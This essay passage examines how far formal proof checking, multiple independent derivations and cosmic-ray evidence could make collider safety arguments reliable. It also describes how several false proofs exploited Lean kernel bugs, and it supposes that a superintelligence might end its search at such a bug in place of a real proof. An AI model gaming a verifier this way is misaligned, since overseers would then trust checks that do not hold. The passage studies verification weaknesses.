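Formalization was until recently so laborious that nobody would have demanded it of a long physics argument, but AI has made it much faster. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that has in some cases produced a complete, machine-verified proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours. In July, according to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician who received a 12-page counterexample from an AI model refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later his correspondent replied that another model had formalized it. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, each of which the model had formalized itself.

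A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean formalizations. A company representative said about half of the release had not been fully verified, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

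The errors were found quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems.

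Withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up 2.4 per cent of the total. This is not an error rate, because some revisions were minor and more mistakes may turn up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

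A kernel catches mistakes like sign errors, so the three withdrawn papers were probably among those that nobody had formalized. This suggests that a very capable reasoner may still make ordinary mistakes when nothing checks its work. A superintelligence could presumably formalize all of its mathematics as it worked. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and only 17 more to formalize and verify it.

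### False proofs that Lean accepted

The Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that Lean's kernel accepted, but the disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

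skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from de Moura's postmortem. The bug was in how the kernel handles a new type whose definition places it inside another type. To check such a definition, the kernel temporarily rewrites it in a simpler form. Some of the definition's parameters could disappear in the rewriting, so the kernel never checked them. A programmer could put an ill-formed expression in one of those parameters and make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, so the exploit had to send the definition straight to the kernel.

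Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, Lean's main independent checker. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel had missed, but this version failed to check the name of a type when a proof extracted one component from a larger object. The false proof exploited both bugs with an ill-formed expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted.

De Moura calls the bugs unrelated. *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, by the security firm VulnCheck, gives some reason to doubt this, since it says the official kernel also failed to check the type's name. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the design. Separate programs can therefore share a mistake, which is a small example of common-cause failure.

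Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. But this was not an isolated bug:

- In January, Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, gave a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that smuggled a negative number into the kernel as a natural number.
- On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean (2026) announced the repair of another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.
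- The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five bugs that could let a false proof through, including those of Hulin and Kumar. Two of the five also affected the tool that the developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

Other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions some in Isabelle, an older system, "among many other proof assistants".

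A false proof can also get through without a kernel bug. Lean has a shortcut that lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code, which runs faster than the kernel's own evaluation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different answers, and derives a contradiction from this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The shortcut did appear in Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof, which would have warned anyone who read the list.

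People built these false proofs on purpose, and many of the exploits bypassed Lean's normal front end. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to hit one of the bugs by accident. Someone who tries to formalize a false claim is much more likely to find that the proof cannot be completed, as in the Tooby-Smith case. Later users can also rerun old proofs on a repaired kernel, which is far easier than refereeing a paper again.

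Unlike an honest mathematician, a superintelligence may search for anything the kernel will accept, and if a bug offers an easier route than a real proof, the search may end at the bug. The stronger the search, the less a record of rare accidental failures applies to it. But a superintelligence could also greatly improve the checker. Because kernels are small, it could write many of them and search each for bugs. It could also prove that a kernel follows its logical rules correctly, but it would still have to take the rules partly on trust, because a consistent system strong enough for this proof cannot prove its own consistency.

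### Random hardware faults

Even a perfect kernel runs on a physical machine. A stray particle or an electrical disturbance can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1, and in principle the flip could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Most flips would have no effect, crash the program, or make it reject a valid proof.

Error correction can make random faults of this kind extremely rare. The simplest method stores each bit three times and takes the majority value. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip, and the probability of that is about 3 × 10⁻¹². With five copies, at least three must flip, and the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷. Real computer memory uses codes that need fewer extra bits. One can also repeat the entire check on other machines.

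Repetition works because random faults occur independently in different copies, but it does not catch design errors. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Every chip of that design made the same mistakes, so repeating the calculation on another one would not have revealed them. Using different processor designs would help catch such errors, just as using different kernels helps catch software bugs.

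### The specification gap

Even with a perfect kernel and perfect hardware, a formal proof can fail to protect anyone if the theorem differs from the claim that people need to be true.

The file-compression program lean-zip is a good test case because AI agents both wrote it and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for any file smaller than one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked the program over a weekend with deliberately malformed inputs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which set aside far too little memory when a program requested a very large amount. The other was in the part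 of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes could crash the program.

Even a flawless implementation could satisfy that theorem and be useless. For example, a program that left every file unchanged would return the original data without compressing anything. The theorem is worth proving, but it covers only part of what people mean by a working compression program.

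Fonseca and colleagues reached similar results in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems in which many computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. The bugs arose where the real systems violated assumptions the proofs relied on. This is strong evidence that verification works where people apply it, and that the remaining errors tend to come from the proofs' assumptions about the real system.

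Sometimes a correct proof doesn't apply to the actual system because its mathematics is idealised. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out any one person's data. Its proofs use real numbers, but computers round numbers, and the developers of Lean cite an attack by Ilya Mironov that used the rounding to defeat the protection. The theorem was true of a computer that doesn't round, so Ord and colleagues would call this a model error.

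For a pure theorem, the gap between the formal statement and its intended meaning can be very small. Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits. Nobody needs to read all those lines, because the theorem is one sentence about powers of whole numbers, and a reader can check that the formal statement matches it. A theorem that a collider will not destroy the Earth would need formal definitions of the beams, the detector, the planet and every relevant process. A mistake in any of these definitions could leave the theorem true but irrelevant to the real collider. Tooby-Smith wrote and checked his Lean statements by hand, without extensive use of AI, and he offers this as extra assurance that they mean what he intended. People might have no practical way to check a superintelligence's formalization of a whole collider by hand.

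### A million times fewer calculation errors

Suppose a safety argument has these hypothetical chances of error: 10⁻³ for the calculation, 10⁻⁴ for the model and 10⁻⁴ for the theory. Because these chances are so small, the probability that the argument fails, P(¬A), is very nearly their sum. The table shows how P(¬A) changes as formal checking reduces the chance of a calculation error and the other two chances stay fixed.

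| Chance of calculation error | Argument failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Making the mathematics a million times more reliable cuts the total chance of a flaw only about sixfold, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first hundredfold improvement. If the chance of disaster given a flaw stays at one in a thousand, the flawed-argument floor falls from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. In practice it would probably fall by less, because calculation errors are usually less dangerous than other flaws.

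If the calculation error were instead 10⁻² and the model and theory errors 10⁻⁶ each, the same check would cut the total error about 5,000-fold. Formal checking helps most when the mathematics is the weakest part of the argument. The weak point of the 1999 claim that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole was its assumption that space has three dimensions, which perfect arithmetic would not have fixed.

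### Formalizing the model

A superintelligence could also bring part of the model, not just the calculations, into the formal argument. Physlib, the Lean library for physics to which Tooby-Smith contributes, shows how. Its contributors choose a starting point, mark it as an input and prove what follows from it. Later they can replace that input with something more fundamental and prove the old input from it. In the two-Higgs formalization, the inputs include the mathematical form of the fields, the formula for the potential and the definition of stability.

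Formalizing an argument helps expose its assumptions. A formal version of the 1999 black-hole claim would state the number of dimensions in its definitions or hypotheses. A physicist, or a machine working through the list of assumptions, could change that number and see which steps of the proof fail.

Formal proof checking also turns some model errors into calculation errors. A formal prediction of an asteroid's path could include a proof that leaving out the smaller planets shifts the path by less than a stated distance, and the kernel would reject the argument if the bound were wrong. A formal proof that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield at most eight megatons could have passed the kernel if it had assumed that the listed reactions were the only ones that mattered. That assumption would have been false, because the list left out the lithium-7 reactions, but the proof would still have been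 valid. A superintelligence might instead derive the list of reactions, and their rates, from the theory of the forces inside the nucleus. It would then be unable to prove that the lithium-7 reactions could be left out.

For a collider, the deeper theory is the Standard Model, which physicists use very successfully but mathematicians have not yet defined completely and rigorously. Rigorously constructing a simpler theory of the same general kind is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's October manuscripts did not include a solution. A superintelligence might well find one, but until then a formal proof about collisions would have to start from approximations whose accuracy nobody has fully proved.

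Some inputs come only from measurement, such as the number of lead nuclei among cosmic rays in the strangelet argument of Dar, De Rújula and Heinz. A proof assistant can carry an uncertainty range for that number through every later step, but it cannot establish that the true number lies within the range. It also cannot establish that engineers built the machine as designed or that the beam has the energy shown on the control panel, because checking those facts requires instruments and inspections.

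If all this work removed the model error in the example entirely, the argument failure probability would fall to about 10⁻⁴, a twelfth of its starting value, and almost all of what remained would come from possible errors in the theory. A superintelligence could reduce that part too by proving safety from weaker assumptions, so that the result held for a family of possible theories and not only for the Standard Model. It would still have to decide how wide to make the family, and the kernel would accept a valid proof even if the family left out the true theory.

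## Do several independent derivations multiply the error away?

No argument can remove the flawed-argument floor completely, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument for the same claim can lower it, because the claim loses its support only if both arguments fail. A superintelligence could presumably produce hundreds of separate derivations, but how far they would lower the floor depends on how often they would fail together.

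### The best and worst cases

Engineers who argue for the safety of a reactor or an aircraft call each separate line of reasoning an argument leg. Suppose a safety claim has two legs, each with a 10⁻³ chance of being unsound. If learning that one leg is unsound does not change the probability that the other is, the failures are independent, and both legs fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. If P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flaw, stays at one in a thousand, the second leg lowers the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

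The two figures of 10⁻³ do not by themselves justify multiplying them. If nobody knows how the legs are related, probability theory gives only a range, the Fréchet bounds. The chance that both legs fail is at most the smaller of the two failure probabilities, and at least their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). Here the range runs from zero to 10⁻³. The chance is 10⁻³ if every flaw that defeats one leg also defeats the other, in which case the second leg adds nothing. It is zero if the legs never fail together, which would be better than independence. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, say that someone who knows the weaknesses of one argument may be able to build a second that avoids them. They think true independence is unlikely in practice.

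*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a different formula for each way the parts of an argument can relate. In one example, an assessor has 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence in three subclaims. If the subclaims back each other up and the doubts about them are independent, the combined confidence is 99.7 per cent. If they overlap completely, it is 90 per cent, the same as for the strongest subclaim alone. If the conclusion needs all three to be true, it is 61 per cent with independence and could be as low as 55 per cent without it.

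Bloomfield and Rushby also treat independence as a claim that needs its own support. In another example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent gives 0.5 per cent, or 99.5 per cent confidence. But if the assessor is only 90 per cent confident that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, they multiply 99.5 per cent by 0.9 and get about 89.5 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone.

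That seems too severe, because it gives the legs no credit at all when they are not independent. Even then, the Fréchet bound limits the joint doubt to 5 per cent. Averaging the two possibilities gives a total doubt of at most (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 5) = 0.95 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the legs are dependent. The same calculation for two legs at 10⁻³ gives

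(0.9 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.1 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁴.

To get even within a factor of two of 10⁻⁶, one would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that the legs are independent.

### One mistake that defeats every leg

A common-cause failure is a single mistake or false assumption that defeats several legs at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that any one leg fails, and let β be the fraction of that probability that comes from causes shared by every leg. With n legs, the probability that all of them fail is about

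βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The term βp is the chance of a shared failure. The other term is the chance that all n legs fail for separate reasons. If p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, two legs fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Here are the results for other values of β, with p still at 10⁻³:

| Shared fraction β | Two legs | Three legs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
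| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

With β at 0.1, the second leg cuts the failure probability about tenfold, and the third cuts it by less than 1 per cent. A thousand more legs would barely reduce it further, because βp does not depend on the number of legs. The model is crude, since a real mistake might defeat two legs out of five but not the other three. But in general, adding legs cannot reduce the total failure probability below the chance of a mistake that they all share.

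The legs of a safety argument also share a conclusion, which makes their failures dependent in a way that the failures of machine parts are not. (This follows from the definitions; none of the works cited here makes the point.) If an experiment would cause a disaster, every argument that it cannot is unsound, however different those arguments are. So anyone who says that two such legs fail independently, each with probability 10⁻³, has already assumed that the chance of disaster is at most 10⁻⁶.

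How much a convincing second argument lowers the risk depends on how likely it would be to turn up even if the experiment were dangerous. Suppose the risk is 10⁻⁶ after the first argument, and a safe experiment would almost certainly yield a second. If a dangerous experiment would yield a second only once in a thousand times, finding one lowers the risk to about 10⁻⁹. But if the first argument contains a mistake that half of all physicists would repeat, the second only halves the risk.

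### Programs written apart that failed together

The best evidence on whether people working separately make different mistakes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

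Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared each version's 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

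Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

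About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They did not blame the specification. Programmers from both universities made the same mistakes. One of them had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had the most experience with this kind of software.

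The programs were small and the programmers were students, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But according to Shape of Code, others have since replicated the finding, with varying rates of shared faults.

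In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used 23 models in five coding systems to generate 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

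Combining the programs in threes and taking a majority vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. But the figures imply that independent programs would have averaged only about 0.3 failures per triple, and that the triples that did fail averaged about 416, more than the average single program. Voting worked very well unless two of the three programs had the same bug, in which case it didn't help.

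Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counts at least 424 joint failures within each language, so nearly all of the 429 inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. A superintelligence that derived the same result in three mathematical formalisms might likewise gain little assurance if the difficulty lay in the physics.

### When more evidence lowers confidence

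The legs of a safety argument can share a weakness even when they look much less alike than three versions of a program. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. One leg is a long run of tests without a failure, as judged by an "oracle", a procedure for deciding whether each output was right. The other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The legs are linked because whoever got the specification wrong may well have got the oracle wrong too.

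In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt about the claim. The two together leave 4.5 per cent, which is a real improvement but well short of the 1.4 per cent that multiplying the doubts would give. In another example, the proof alone leaves a 12 per cent doubt, the tests alone leave 7.4 per cent, and both together leave 6.2 per cent, so adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt very little.

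They also found a case in which a favourable result lowers confidence. An expert starts with 80 per cent confidence in the claim. After 10,006 tests without a failure, this rises to 99.96 per cent. The program then passes the proof as well, and confidence falls to 96.7 per cent, although the proof on its own would have raised it from 80 to 96.6 per cent.

This happens because the expert thought the program had only about a 1 per cent chance of being perfect. If the specification were correct, the proof attempt would almost always have exposed a fault, whereas Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. A wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, which would have reported that the program passed its tests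 whatever the program did.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such beliefs, since the example requires them to start out nearly certain that the specification is correct. They show only that confidence can fall this way. But the reasoning also applies to a superintelligence whose hundred derivations all agree. Their agreement is strong evidence only if some of them would probably have disagreed had the claim been false. If all hundred started from the same questionable approximation, they would have agreed even if the claim were false.

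More evidence of one kind also reduces doubt only so far. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a test that supports a claim with 99 per cent confidence if its assumptions are true. A 1 per cent doubt about the assumptions roughly doubles the total doubt, to 2 per cent. If the claim might be false whenever the assumptions are, no amount of testing of the same kind can bring the doubt below 1 per cent. They also cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Many separate teams made these measurements and checked each other's work, but physicists still overestimated how accurate the measurements were.

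### The three legs of the black-hole argument

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's 2008 study for combining several arguments. By their account it has three legs, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- **Evaporation.** Several different physical theories predict that a microscopic black hole would decay rapidly.
- **Loss of charge.** Suppose black holes do not evaporate. Cosmic rays would then make them too, and matter would slow a charged one until it stopped inside the Earth. The Earth has survived, so the LHC could be dangerous only if black holes quickly shed their charge, which would let the fast ones from cosmic rays pass straight through. But a black hole that cannot evaporate probably cannot shed its charge either.
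- **Survival of dense stars.** Suppose black holes are both stable and neutral. If extra dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. If they affect gravity at larger distances, it could grow quickly, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers observe such stars surviving for far longer than that.

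The probability that all three fail is

P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂|¬A₁) × P(¬A₃|¬A₁,¬A₂).

Ord and colleagues put no numbers on these terms, so suppose, for illustration, that each leg has a one in a hundred chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻⁶. But if black holes turned out not to evaporate, physicists would have misunderstood something important about them and should trust their other claims about black holes less. If that raised the other two chances to one in ten, the probability of all three failing would be 10⁻⁴.

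Ord and colleagues do not trace what the legs have in common, but their description shows one link, which is that evaporation and loss of charge both depend on quantum effects near a black hole. This link partly helps, because something that prevents evaporation will probably also prevent the loss of charge. The charge leg then works and covers a weakness in the first argument, as Bloomfield and Littlewood suggested a second argument could. But some unknown effect might stop evaporation without stopping the loss of charge, and that would defeat both legs.

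The charge and star arguments both assume that cosmic rays would produce the same kind of black hole as the LHC, and often enough for the effects to show, so a mistake in that assumption could weaken both. All three arguments also use extensions of present theory to describe microscopic black holes, and Ord and colleagues think it quite possible that every theory the study considered is inadequate. The same two physicists wrote all three arguments, so a shared habit of thought could have affected each of them.

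The argument from stars is probably the most independent of the three, because it relies on observations of old stars and does not need a quantum theory of evaporation. Ord and colleagues are surely right that the three arguments together are much stronger than any one alone. But the arguments overlap too much to justify multiplying their three small failure probabilities.

### Copies and rival systems

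Two copies of one AI system have the same training, so they probably have the same blind spots. If they worked separately, each might avoid some of the other's random slips, but any false belief about physics they had learned would probably appear in both derivations. The evidence so far gives little hope that using systems from different companies would make the derivations independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different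 companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

In the same study, models also marked each other's answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. An AI reviewer could miss a flaw in a safety argument for the same reason.

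Two studies from 2026 also found that different language models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured how closely the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match; for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent.

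These figures may overstate the problem. Models can choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because it is especially tempting. If the answer key is wrong, good models that all answer correctly will appear to share a mistake, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. A surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from other research. None of these studies tested long derivations in physics, and their models were far from superintelligent.

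Instead of going by majority vote, the operators could also refuse to run the experiment unless every derivation agreed, so that a single dissenting system would be enough to stop it. The dangerous errors would then be those that every system made. A proof checker could usually settle a mathematical dispute, although two Lean checkers once accepted the same false proof.

Showing by testing that shared errors are rare would be very hard. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence between software versions when the required reliability is extremely high. Similarly, showing with 95 per cent confidence that two systems fail together on no more than one in a million safety arguments would require about three million representative arguments with known answers, and no joint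 failure on any of them. Nobody has such a collection for physics at unexplored energies.

Greater intelligence might even increase β, the fraction of failures that are shared, while reducing the total number. Better reasoners make fewer careless mistakes, which are the mistakes most likely to differ between them. A larger share of the remaining errors would come from incomplete or misleading evidence, and reasoners with the same evidence would tend to make the same errors. For example, ten brilliant physicists estimating the Earth's age in 1890 would all have left out radioactive heat, because radioactivity had not yet been discovered.

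The earlier example of formal checking gave a single argument a 10⁻³ chance of a calculation error and a 10⁻⁴ chance each of a model error and a theory error. Suppose a second system shares 1 per cent of the calculation errors, 30 per cent of the model errors and all of the theory errors (these fractions are invented). The chance that both derivations fail is then about

10⁻⁵ + (3 × 10⁻⁵) + 10⁻⁴ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁴,

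plus about 10⁻⁶ for unrelated failures that happen to coincide. The second derivation cuts the argument failure probability from 1.2 × 10⁻³ by a factor of about eight, and most of what remains is theory error. If further systems shared the same errors, even a hundred of them would not bring it below 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

To reduce the chance of error further, a superintelligence would do better to vary the premises than the reasoner. It could derive safety once from the detailed theory of the collisions and again from a general principle that also holds in many rival theories. The second argument might then survive an error in the detailed theory. But Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that people who deliberately make two arguments different need some idea of the weaknesses they are guarding against. To guard against flaws it had no reason to suspect, a superintelligence would need at least one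 argument that depended as little as possible on theory, such as one based on evidence that similar collisions had already happened without harm.

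## Can evidence from nature stand in for theory?

The cosmic-ray argument depends less on theory than any other argument for the safety of colliders. In its simplest form it needs only a count of past collisions and the fact that no disaster followed them. If it works, it holds even when physicists have the wrong laws, an error that proof checking and extra derivations cannot guard against.

### Counting past collisions

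Hut and Rees (1983) first used the argument in *How stable is our vacuum?* to address the fear of vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum would spread at nearly the speed of light, so a decay anywhere in our past light cone (the places and times from which light could have reached us by now) would already have destroyed us. They estimated that cosmic rays had collided in that region some 10⁵ times at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more. One GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The LHC's proton collisions reach at most 14,000 GeV, about one seven-millionth of 10¹¹ GeV.

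To turn a count into a limit, suppose that each of N past collisions had the same chance p of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᴺᵖ.

If each collision had a 3/N chance of causing a disaster, the chance that N natural collisions would all be harmless would be about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. Observing N harmless collisions therefore rules out any chance above 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Physicists usually drop the 3 and say that the chance per collision is at most about 1/N. An experiment with n collisions then has a total risk of at most about n/N.

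Jaffe and colleagues did this calculation for RHIC, whose operators expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. They estimated that 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in our past light cone. Dividing the first number by the second gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would ever trigger vacuum decay. The calculation uses the measured flux of cosmic rays and the size and age of the universe, but no theory of how a decay might start.

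Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth, while about 10¹⁷ collisions were due to take place in each of the LHC's two main detectors. The collisions on Earth are therefore equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and those across the visible universe to about 10³¹.

But natural collisions are much rarer at higher energies. In the formula that Jaffe and colleagues use, a tenfold rise in energy cuts the count about 2,500-fold. At 10¹¹ GeV, Hut and Rees estimate only 10⁵ collisions. A collider running at that energy and at the LHC's rate of a billion collisions per second would match that number in a ten-thousandth of a second. After that, n/N would exceed 1 and set no limit.

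### What counts as an equivalent collision

The 10⁴⁷ collisions were between iron nuclei, but RHIC collides gold. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are 10¹⁰ times rarer. Counting only those collisions, Jaffe and colleagues give a limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶. (They seem to have left out their formula's factor for the mass of the nucleus, which would make the limit about 6 × 10⁻²⁵.) The iron and gold limits are both tiny, but choosing between them depends on whether iron can stand in for gold, which cannot be settled by counting cosmic rays.

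Two Soviet physicists had disagreed about this years earlier. In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, Okun (2002) recalls shivering when he first thought that a collider might set off vacuum decay, then reassuring himself that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe. Andrei Sakharov rejected this argument because "nobody had collided two nuclei of lead". Hut dealt with heavy nuclei in 1984 by counting their collisions among cosmic rays. But Sakharov still had a point about the logic, because we need a theory of what triggers vacuum decay to know whether it matters that the nuclei are lead.

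Jaffe and colleagues faced a similar choice over energy. A gold collision at RHIC has more total energy than a collision at any earlier machine, but they argue that total energy is the wrong measure of danger, since a bat hitting a fastball involves far more. They think the amount of energy concentrated in a very small volume matters, and other colliders had already surpassed RHIC on that measure. They accept that RHIC was new in producing high energy densities over a larger volume and with more quarks. Anyone who suspected that volume was the trigger could not use any of the proton collisions as evidence of safety.

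The speed of the products makes no difference to vacuum decay, because a bubble large enough to grow would do so whatever its initial speed. But a collider can make slow strangelets or black holes, which are more dangerous than the fast ones that cosmic rays would make in matter at rest. The Moon's survival is therefore weaker evidence that the slow ones are safe. If strangelets form only in gold collisions, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest, the Moon's survival provides no useful limit on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues doubted all three assumptions.

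Experiments can test some of these judgements. After RHIC opened, physicists there collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in mass. Ellis and colleagues report that the same model of a hot gas of particles describes the products of copper and gold collisions. The products' speeds were also spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. These results strengthen the case for using iron as a stand-in for gold, but the measurements covered only known particles, and a strangelet might behave differently.

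A figure like 2 × 10⁻²⁶ therefore still depends on the assumption that the natural collisions were equivalent to those in the experiment, and the chance that this assumption is wrong is probably far larger than the figure itself. The argument from nature is valuable mainly because it tends to fail for different reasons from a theoretical one, since a physicist who misunderstands the vacuum can still count cosmic rays correctly.

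### Survivors always see a safe past

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out another gap in inferring a small p from a clean record. This inference treats survival as a result that could have gone the other way and been noticed. Nobody can notice their own planet's destruction, so people will look back on an unbroken past whether the laws of physics are safe or not. Tegmark and Bostrom say our survival does not even seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region every 10,000 years and the Earth has been extremely lucky.

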